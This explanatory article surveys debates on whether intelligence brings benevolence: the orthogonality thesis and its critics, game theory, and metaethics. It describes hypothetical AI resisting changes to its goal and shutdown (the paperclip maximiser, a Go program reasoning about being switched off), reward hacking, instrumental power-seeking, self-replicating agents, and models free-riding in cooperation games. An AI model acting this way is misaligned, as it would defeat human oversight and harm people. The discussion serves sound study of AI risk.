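# Are smarter agents kinder? Intelligence, benevolence, and cooperation and conflict among superintelligent minds

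## What does it mean to ask whether smarter agents are kinder?

Agents far more intelligent and powerful than humans may one day exist, or may already exist elsewhere in the universe. They could include artificial intelligence (AI) systems, extraterrestrials and post-humans, meaning descendants or successors of humans whose abilities far exceed those of people today, such as enhanced people or minds copied from a brain into a computer. How such agents would treat weaker ones and one another is a question for moral philosophy, game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and, more recently, AI research. In the extreme case, such an agent is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind far better than the most gifted humans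 at nearly everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgement and dealing with other people. This definition excludes chess computers, which excel in only one narrow domain, and corporations, which achieve things that no individual could but are not single, integrated intellects.

The question is much older than computers. In Western thought the superior beings were gods and angels, and people wondered whether they would "treasure, tolerate, ignore, or eradicate us", as *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) puts it. H. G. Wells replaced the gods and angels with Martian invaders in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Scientists took up the subject about sixty years later, when they began to consider listening for signals from other stars. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorted the outcomes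 that writers had imagined by whether they would help or hurt humanity. By then Bostrom had asked the question about machines. In his 2003 paper, he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. A mind might therefore be excellent at working out what is right and still want something else.

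### Intelligence, rationality and power

In everyday speech, "smart" can suggest "wise", and "wise" can suggest "good". A definition of intelligence that included goodness would settle the question in advance, so most of the literature uses a narrower one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, compares this to economists' idea of rationality, plus great skill at getting what one wants, which presumably requires mostly true beliefs about the world. An agent whose only aim is to count blades of grass can be highly intelligent in this sense.

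Rationality often means more than skill at planning. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational, but the man may still be a superb planner who arranges all his painful operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom's argument requires only that he is not stupid. Several arguments that reason leads to morality concern rationality in the fuller sense, so they could be true of every fully rational being and still fail for some very capable planners.

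Power is the ability to get what one wants, even when others resist. Intelligence is one source of it. Weapons, wealth, numbers and a head start are others, so a dull emperor may have far more power than a brilliant prisoner. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be powerful as well as intelligent, because its planning and technology might let it defeat any attempt to stop it. Baum and colleagues infer the power of extraterrestrials from their probable age. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so a civilisation able to reach Earth has very likely had longer to develop, and any contact would go the way it wanted. We can't infer from either argument what the more powerful side would want.

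Philosophers distinguish final goals, which people pursue for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to something else. For almost everyone, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal. People file to avoid trouble with the authorities, which would interfere with final goals such as a comfortable family life. Bostrom, who uses this example, notes that people with all sorts of final goals file tax returns. An observer who sees only the completed return therefore learns almost nothing about what the taxpayer ultimately cares about. It is similarly difficult to infer an agent's final goals from its good behavior.

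### Care, cooperation, indifference and hostility

A strong agent may treat a weak one well because it is benevolent, meaning that it cares about the weak agent's welfare for its own sake. Or it may cooperate instrumentally, helping or sparing the weak agent because doing so serves its own goals. Baum and colleagues draw a parallel with the protection of nature. Conservationists protect an ecosystem for the good of the humans who depend on it, while preservationists protect it for the ecosystem's own good. The two groups may treat the same forest identically for long periods, but once it stops being useful to humans, only the preservationists still have a reason to protect it.

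An indifferent agent gives the weaker party's welfare no weight and sees no benefit to itself in helping. A hostile agent tries to harm the weaker party, either because it wants the harm itself or because it sees that party as a threat.

An indifferent agent can kill people as surely as a hostile one. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes a superintelligence whose top goal, through a mistake by well-meaning programmers, is to manufacture paperclips. It converts the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine doesn't hate anyone, but people die because it has another use for the material they live on. If they try to change its goal, it resists, since a changed goal would mean fewer paperclips. Extraterrestrials could do similar damage unintentionally, and Baum and colleagues list disease, invasive species and physics experiments gone wrong among the possible causes.

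Indifference can also be harmless. The same paper compares an extraterrestrial visitor to a scuba diver who photographs a sea anemone and swims on. Indifference is dangerous when the stronger agent's plans require something the weaker one needs to live, as the paperclip maker's do and the diver's do not. An agent with modest aims, or a very distant one, may be safe. An agent whose goal always benefits from more matter and energy is not safe, and a great many goals are like this.

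Benevolence also does not guarantee safety, because it matters whom or what an agent cares about. Bostrom warned that developers might build a superintelligence that serves only themselves. At the other extreme, Baum and colleagues consider a "universalist" civilisation, one that values something such as life or happiness equally wherever it occurs. It might destroy humanity if it concluded that it could produce more life or happiness from the same resources. A weak party's safety therefore depends partly on whether the strong one cares about welfare in general or about the particular beings who already exist.

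### Four possible answers

One answer is that intelligence makes agents kinder. Socrates held that virtue is a form of knowledge, so nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant grounded moral agency in reason. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines a modern version that combines moral realism and moral internalism. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motive or reason to do it. If both are true, a superintelligence that discovered the moral truths would have some motive to act on them.

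Many people seem to find this answer natural. Across nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* by Myers and Everett found that people infer morality from intelligence. The later studies separated moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes) from moral motivation (wanting to help, to be fair and to avoid harm), and told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals. Participants still expected an agent that became more intelligent to become more morally motivated. In one study, expected moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation for an AI and about half that for a human. These results are about what people believe, so they are not evidence that the belief is true. They do suggest that intuition is a poor guide here, since participants inferred motives from a description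 that did not mention them.

The opposite answer is that intelligence makes agents crueller, or at least more selfish, because a better reasoner sees more clearly when it can gain by exploiting others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested language models in a public goods game, where each player can contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and free-riders take the benefit without contributing. Some models that reason at length before answering became free-riders. But cooperative models were 63 percentage points more likely than defecting ones to use cooperative arguments, and the paper concludes that reliable cooperation depends less on general reasoning than on this orientation toward cooperation.

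Others answer that intelligence has no bearing on final goals. The best-known statement of this view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, likewise doubt that a highly intelligent AI would be benevolent unless someone designed it to be. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants that at least some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect, but treats this as a contingent fact about humans. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it does not rule out a correlation between intelligence and kindness among the minds that actually exist. Myers and Everett point to evidence that the more capable of today's AI models tend to agree better with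 human moral intuitions, and attribute this largely to developers' deliberate efforts at safety training.

The remaining answer is that intelligence matters only through the circumstances in which agents arise and meet. Aggressive civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, in which case those that last long enough to travel between stars would be mostly peaceful. Baum and colleagues give this as one reason to hope for cooperative extraterrestrials, and the argument does not assume that intelligence makes beings gentle. Among AI agents, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that how researchers frame a task, or what role they suggest to a model, can dramatically change its behaviour towards others. This answer is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, they must come from evolution, upbringing,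 design or training, and the agent's situation then determines how it acts on them.

### Who meets whom, and in what kind of world

"Kinder" can also refer to two different relations. A superintelligence would be much stronger than present-day humans, so the main issue is whether it has any reason to spare or help them. Two superintelligences of similar strength could seriously damage each other, so the main issue is whether they can strike a bargain and keep it. An agent might be fair to its equals and ruthless to everyone else, as many human societies have been, so evidence about one relation does not necessarily apply to the other.

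It also matters how power is distributed. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can control the major features of its domain and prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody can challenge, or even a moral code that all agents enforce on one another. A world government on Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach. In a multipolar world, several powerful agents coexist and none controls the rest.

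Singletons can be good, bad or neutral, but all of them can solve coordination problems, such as arms races that every participant would prefer to avoid. But everything then depends on one agency's goals. When one state among many goes bad, its people may emigrate and its rivals may intervene, whereas a bad singleton leaves nowhere to emigrate and no rival to intervene. In a multipolar world, fear of retaliation and hope of trade give agents instrumental reasons to behave well, though they may still fight one another and harm bystanders.

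### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of why agents fail to cooperate, even when all of them would gain, is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* puts points on the outcomes, with the first player's points written first:

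| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting scores higher either way, and the same holds for the second player, so two players who each reason correctly get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can do better by changing only their own move. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could get 5 points by switching to defection.

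On this analysis more intelligence does not help, because a sharper reasoner only reaches the same conclusion sooner, but enough benevolence does. If the points measure what each player gets for itself, and each player also values the other's points at a fraction *w* of its own, then cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better when *w* exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperation is better when *w* exceeds 1/4. A player who values the other's points at more than two thirds of its own will therefore cooperate whatever the other does. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the payoffs can stand for any goals, and that even two devoted altruists can face the dilemma if they have rival causes.

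Repeating the game can lead players to cooperate even if they are not benevolent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who first studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the pair did not defect in every round. In comments on their report, the mathematician John Nash described a strategy for games with no fixed end: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, a player who always cooperates against this strategy can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*) points. A player who always defects can expect 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), which is no better as long as *p* is at least one half.

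That result depends on each player's power to hurt the other. If a weak agent cannot change a strong agent's points, its threat to stop cooperating is empty, however many rounds remain. The strong agent's conduct then depends on its final goals, or on what third parties might do.

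## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom put forward in 2012, holds that great intelligence hardly limits the final goals an agent can have. This matters if a strong agent's conduct depends on its final goals. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph (hence "orthogonal"), with a possible agent at more or less every point.

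Bostrom thought people misjudge other minds because the ones they know are all so alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but their brains have nearly the same design, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An intelligent extraterrestrial would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about loyalty and reputation if its species was social, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

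The phrase "more or less" in the thesis covers several exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal counts as an agent's own only if it guides the agent's decisions, which takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, including one that respects humans.

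One argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn any fact, even a moral one, without gaining a new motive. Many philosophers think he was wrong, so Bostrom described three ways the thesis could still be true. First, some beliefs might motivate, but an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them. Second, a mind might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Third, engineers might build a powerful optimiser in which nothing works like a human belief or desire, and give it whatever goal they chose. The first possibility is familiar, since people often act against their better judgement when a craving is strong enough. The other two are conjectures about minds that nobody has described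 in detail.

A superintelligence could still be predictable in some ways. Bostrom noted that we might infer its goals from what its designers intended, if they were competent, or from the person whose brain it was modeled on, if there was one. Agents with very different final goals will also often seek the same means, such as survival and resources, a tendency he called instrumental convergence.

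### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom defended the thesis only briefly. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong conceded that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and argued at greater length for a narrower version. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one the agent would need twenty years to identify. He claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He made no claim about how an agent's goals change as it becomes more intelligent.

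The argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that receives a reward signal and chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. Nobody could ever build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But the formula works the same way whatever the reward is for, so if we attach the reward to paperclips, or to saving lives, we get an ideal pursuer of that goal. The thesis seems true for agents of this kind and for any goal that we can measure.

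Armstrong then turned to agents that could exist in the physical universe. Suppose an AIXI-like agent set out to design a machine that could run in our world and achieve its goal there. If it would succeed, then a workable design exists, even if nobody ever finds it. Anyone who denies that such a design exists for every goal must hold that, for some goal, no being of any intelligence could design an agent that pursues it efficiently, and neither could a highly motivated human society with a million years to try. They must also hold that the society could not pursue the goal effectively itself, since a society working towards a goal is a kind of agent. That is hard to believe, because people will work on almost anything for a big enough reward or under a serious enough threat. But these people would pursue the goal only to get the reward or avoid the threat, so the example shows that intelligence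 can serve any goal more clearly than it shows that an intelligent agent can have any goal as its final one.

The next step concerns AIs of roughly human ability, and assumes that people can build them. Some designs have a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a separate planner, which looks for actions that lead to high scores. Engineers could replace the utility function without changing the planner. Armstrong did not want to rely on this, because human brains and neural networks aren't divided this way. He pointed instead to the range of human goals. Humanity includes saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists, and a digital copy of any of them would share that person's goals.

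Engineers could then extend the range further. Holding a gun to someone's head can make them work hard at an arbitrary task without changing how clever they are. A single AI program could play both roles. A simple component would measure progress on the task and threaten an intelligent component whose overriding goal is to survive. The program as a whole would behave as if the task were a final goal. This partly answers the worry about the hired society, because the reward and the worker belong to the same agent.

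Armstrong acknowledged that the thesis looks most vulnerable at the last step, which concerns superintelligences that people could build. The process of design or self-improvement that produced them might favour certain goals. It might be incomplete, so that no superintelligence people built could have certain large classes of goals. Or it might converge, so that they all ended up with one of a few goals. Convergence would have to happen even if designers knew about it and tried to prevent it, and even if self-improving AIs wanted to keep their goals. Armstrong concluded that convergence was very unlikely, but found incompleteness more plausible.

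Armstrong also described a way around any such limit, using an oracle, a superintelligence that answers questions accurately. If a human-level AI with some goal consulted an oracle about what would follow from each of its options, the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. If no such pair can exist, then neither can oracles. The argument depends on the assumption that prediction can be separated from wanting, which several later critics deny. Armstrong did not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build, only to have made it more likely. He thought its main use for designers was as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

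### Possible, easy or likely

People use the word "orthogonality" for three claims. The first is that minds could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The second is that such minds are as easy to build as any others. The third and strongest is that real training and competition will produce them, so that we can learn nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the claim about possibility the weak form and the claim about ease the strong form. To explain the strong form, he asks us to imagine aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and we would remember to eat and do research along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as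 good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that makes them for pay. It doesn't need a blind spot that hides how pointless paperclips are. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, are impossible for any agent, paid or not.

The strong form could be false even if the weak form is true. For example, paperclip makers might be able to stay devoted to paperclips only by avoiding certain thoughts, or they might have special difficulty keeping their goal while improving themselves. Neither form applies to every agent design. Yudkowsky notes that a computable relative of AIXI can care only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and that engineers would find it hard to make it care about diamonds in the outside world.

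Even a proof of both forms of the thesis would not show which minds will actually exist. A shoemaker could make a size 5 left shoe and a size 12 right shoe as easily as a matching pair, but shops don't stock such pairs because hardly anyone wants them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom and Armstrong showed almost nothing about how likely different combinations of intelligence and goals are, but that many readers came away believing the two are statistically independent. In a small poll by its author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. These polls are too small to show how common the misreading is.

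The misreading makes a large practical difference. The thesis does not imply that superintelligences will draw their goals at random from all possible goals. If they did, very few would have goals compatible with human survival, and catastrophe would be almost certain. The essay points out that nearly all developers want AIs that do not wipe out the world, so if friendly goals are about as easy to install as others, most AIs may have them. It may also be impossible to model social behaviour well without some genuine social feeling, in which case certain abilities would bring certain motives with them. Bostrom, on the other hand, remarks that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values, but this is also a claim about likelihood and needs its own evidence.

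The thesis no more supports the fear that superintelligence is malicious by nature than the hope that it is kind. Yudkowsky contrasts it with two "inevitablist" views: that any AI will end up caring only about its own survival, and that any AI will reject a silly goal and come to value all sapient life. If almost any goal is possible, people can build a kind AI, but they can also mistakenly build one that isn't kind and won't become so on its own.

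Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that intelligence by itself does not create a wish to dominate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) develops the same idea. Natural selection favoured organisms that took resources from their rivals, which led to pecking orders, coups and wars. Developers and users instead select AI systems for their usefulness, which tends to make the systems submissive, even to the point of flattery. This is a good reason not to expect AI systems to want power as a final goal. But an agent that does not want power for its own sake could still seek it as a means to something else, much as a person who does not love money may need a lot of it to build a hospital.

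### Two senses of "intelligence"

The orthogonality thesis has attracted so much attention because it is a premise in an argument that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction. The other premise, as stated in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind that humans have but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true.

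Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout does not repair the argument. If the word means general intelligence, a mind better than ours at nearly everything should be able to step back from its goals, find them wanting and change them, as people sometimes do. If it means instrumental intelligence, superhuman ability need not be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent.

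That takes the ability to step outside a task and see it in a wider frame. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine that can widen its frame this far should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to suppose that the machine would think of killing its opponents but never have that thought.

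Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine can consider any proposition that humans can. But it won't necessarily accept the proposition, because greater intelligence also means accepting fewer falsehoods. Nobody expects a superintelligence to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine uses "better" to mean "better for winning at Go", it will not believe that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, because in that sense the claim is false.

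Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely change a final goal. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and while it is deciding, that standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead will work out which choice leads to more paperclips, and will normally keep its goal. In one exception Häggström imagines, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip in reach, unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser would agree for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, so the word can have the same sense in both premises.

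The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence that wanted paperclips could not come to see that ecosystems matter more by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that an agent that changed its mind this way never had paperclips as its final goal, and must have wanted them only until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that highly intelligent minds can have fixed final goals, which is part of the dispute. The answer would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would learn and obey.

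His reply does answer the charge that the argument is invalid. We can define intelligence as skill at achieving goals in any setting, include wide frames and moral reasoning in it, and still find no contradiction in a brilliant agent that wants only to win at Go. Müller and Cannon have a stronger case if we read them as doubting that such an agent is likely. The only general intelligences they could observe were humans, and humans do revise their goals, though Häggström attributes this partly to confusion about what we want. Even if their objection succeeded, it would not be very reassuring. They think a superintelligence might conclude on ethical grounds that humanity should end. They also think instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

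Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's final goal moving through the space of all possible goals as the AI learns and reflects. Where the goal can settle remains in dispute. Orthogonality holds in practice as well as in principle if the goal can settle almost anywhere, but not if every path leads to the same point. There may instead be a moderate number of resting places, in which case designers would have to start the AI in a region that leads to a good one.

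### Do beliefs and values separate?

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and "diagonality", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor argues that agents do not generally divide into a belief-like part that improves with intelligence and a value-like part that stays the same. Some parts of a mind combine belief and value, and these parts change as the mind learns, but the changes do not necessarily lead all minds to the same goals.

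Taylor gives the strong form a mathematical reading in terms of code complexity, which we can think of as the length of the shortest program that would implement something. The strong form then implies roughly that

complexity of the agent ≈ complexity of its intelligence + complexity of its goal + a constant.

Attaching a goal to a mind requires only enough code to describe the goal, plus a fixed amount to connect the two. If some combination of mind and goal needed much more code than this, we should expect it to turn up less often than we would predict from this formula.

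One reason to doubt the formula is that an agent's values depend on what it can represent. An animal with too simple a brain for social life is unlikely to have the values of social animals, and an animal that cannot do mathematics will not admire an elegant proof. Another reason is that learning changes an agent's ontology, the set of things it takes the world to contain. The concepts of Newton's physics do not map exactly onto those of relativity, so a goal stated in the old terms would have to change slightly to fit the new ones. We might choose the translation that changes the goal least, but this requires a way to measure the change, and Taylor regards the choice of measure as more a preference than something rationality can settle.

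The animal examples show that some goals require a minimum of intelligence, which Bostrom had already allowed. They do not rule out simple goals in very intelligent minds, and Taylor agrees that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. Changes of ontology are a bigger problem for the strong form, because they happen to minds that are growing more intelligent and give us a reason to expect those minds' goals to drift. But if rationality does not determine how an old goal carries over to a new ontology, intelligence alone does not determine where the drift will lead. Taylor nevertheless suspects that intelligence and values are "probably nearly Diagonal", while admitting that it is unclear what "nearly" means. This offers humans little comfort, because Taylor thinks no superintelligence could share existing human values. It could hold only a translation of them, which would no longer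 be the original.

### What would competition select for?

The philosopher Nick Land goes further and argues that the drift has a direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in April 2026, restates his argument. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition are not likely to produce such an agent. According to the essay, the agents that win in the long run will value intelligence itself, along with the knowledge and options that support it.

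The argument depends on how hard it is to keep a fixed goal. "Paperclip" is a concept for creatures of human size. As an agent's physics improves, it has to keep relating its latest picture of the world to bent pieces of wire, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wants only greater capability has to do neither. Things that every agent needs as means would therefore become ends. The essay cites humans as weak evidence, since they evolved a liking for status and for exploring the next valley, and now launch rockets and study abstract mathematics.

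The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources for now, and make its paperclips later. It can see that science is useful without valuing science for its own sake. Yudkowsky adds that if we can think of a better policy for producing paperclips than the one we imagine the agent following, a sufficiently intelligent agent can think of it too. The essay accepts that a paperclip maximiser could do this, but expects its goal to eventually put it at a disadvantage in a long competition.

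How much the burden would matter depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose it slows an agent's growth by 1 percent. When its rival has doubled in size a hundred times, the burdened agent has doubled 99 times and is half as large. Growing from one kilogram to the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe takes fewer than 180 doublings, so even after that much growth by its rival, the burdened agent would be more than a quarter of its rival's size. A burden of 20 percent would be decisive, because after a hundred doublings the rival would be about a million times larger. Land's argument works only if the burden is large or a slight lead is enough for one agent to destroy the other.

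It is also unclear whether competition favours intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed to the great success of ants and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying agents might beat a few brilliant ones. One reply was that ants are not competing with humans to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

The essay treats early victory as the strongest objection. Selection takes time and needs rivals, and an agent with a fixed goal might disable every competitor and become a singleton before selection has much effect. The essay responds that a singleton would still have to think hard to keep its position, because it must repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats that it cannot fully model. This is a good reason to expect a singleton to stay intelligent, but not to expect its goal to change, since it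 can do all that thinking in pursuit of its original goal. The essay also finds it contradictory that an agent reflective enough to defeat everyone would never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the agent could notice this and not mind, just as people who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children do not usually love them any less.

Land's argument offers humans no reassurance. An agent devoted to increasing its own intelligence has no more reason to care about people than a paperclip maximiser does, and it would want the same matter and energy. Land states outright that his argument does not imply any love for humans, and adds that a real superintelligence might be indifferent to whether we survive.

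### What does training produce?

Current AI gives us some evidence about training, if not about superintelligence. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function that scores what a system does, and the system adjusts itself to score higher. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that this can make a system excellent at maximising almost any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. The reward can even be pointless. Systems that play video games often find ways to collect points without playing as the designers intended, such as by moving in circles indefinitely.

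Dung concludes that critics of the thesis need to show that an agent must have particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Skill at video games evidently does not require particular goals. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether handling a wide range of complicated real-world tasks does. His evidence also may not extend to systems that learn in other ways. Moreover, a reward function may make a system highly skilled but leave it with a goal other than the one rewarded. Evolution, for example, favored ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who invented birth control.

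Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models first learn to predict text that people have written and are then trained with reinforcement learning. His argument starts from evolution. No organism can examine everything around it, so organisms evolved quick filters for what matters to their survival. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The taste is both a prediction about the berry and a judgement that it is bad. As organisms evolved more filters and refined them, they became more intelligent, so knowledge and values developed together.

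Heylighen thinks that artificial intelligence must also combine the two because of the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without first checking everything. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player faces 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that traced every consequence of every action in pursuit of a single goal would never act. Language models avoid the problem by directly generating plausible continuations of a text, and what is plausible depends on human writing, including its moral conventions. Heylighen argues that a model asked for a system that maximises paperclip production would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that plausible.

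The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some way of ignoring most of the world, but not that this filter must contain human values. Heylighen's own example of chess suggests that it need not. DeepMind's program AlphaZero cannot search 10^88 sequences either, but it learned which moves to consider by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. Language models take their values from human writing and human feedback, so a mind trained differently might have few of those values. Heylighen has given a reason to expect decent behaviour from AI trained on human writing and feedback, which can be tested on actual models, but he has not shown that intelligence and values are inseparable in general.

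Heylighen is still more reassuring than the other critics. He dismisses the scenario of a selfish AI overpowering humanity, because language models have no drive to survive or compete, and he thinks the real task is to ensure that they intelligently apply the values they have learned. He expects some harm from malicious users, and from models that take unethical steps while trying to help. But he warns that if AI agents could copy themselves independently, and the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to people. Such agents might compete with humans for electricity, for example, so he advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate. Like Land, he expects unrestrained selection to produce agents that pursue their own growth, but he thinks people can still keep AI from undergoing such selection.

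## Would a superintelligence learn what is right and act on it?

Even if a superintelligence started out with a bad goal, it might discover that the goal was wrong and give it up. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discussed this possibility as one of several challenges to the orthogonality thesis. The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
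2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right is moved to do it.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right. In his 2021 paper, Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarks that the universe would then be wonderfully kind, one that permits intelligent matter and also guarantees that such matter will work for the good.

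The argument needs all three premises. Suppose we tell a machine whose only goal is to win at Go that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. It could reply, as Häggström imagines, "Yes, but so what". Even if the Commandments were objectively true, this would not help unless the machine could discover that they were and the discovery motivated it to obey them.

### Who rejects which premise

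Emotivists deny that there are moral truths of this kind, because they think "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and does not state a fact. Prescriptivists such as R. M. Hare also deny it, because they treat moral judgements as a kind of command that applies to everyone. Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie think that people use moral claims to state facts, but that there are no such facts. Moral sceptics reject the second premise because they doubt that anyone could know the moral truths. Externalists reject the third. They think someone can fully believe that an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it, because the motive to act morally comes from a separate desire to be good.

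The 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, covered two of the premises. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports the answers of metaethicists, who study what moral judgements are and whether any are true. About 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on the third premise, with 41 percent for internalism and 45 percent for externalism. The survey had no question on moral scepticism, which plays only a minor role in current debates.

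If metaethicists' answers on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent would accept both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. That link is understandable, because if moral judgements are beliefs about facts, they can be objectively true, but people can believe most facts without caring about them. Treating moral judgements as attitudes makes it easy to see why they move people, but hard to see how they could be objectively true.

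### What internalism implies

Dung grants the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument and still denies that a superintelligence would have to be moral. He points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen in a mind that becomes good at ethics.

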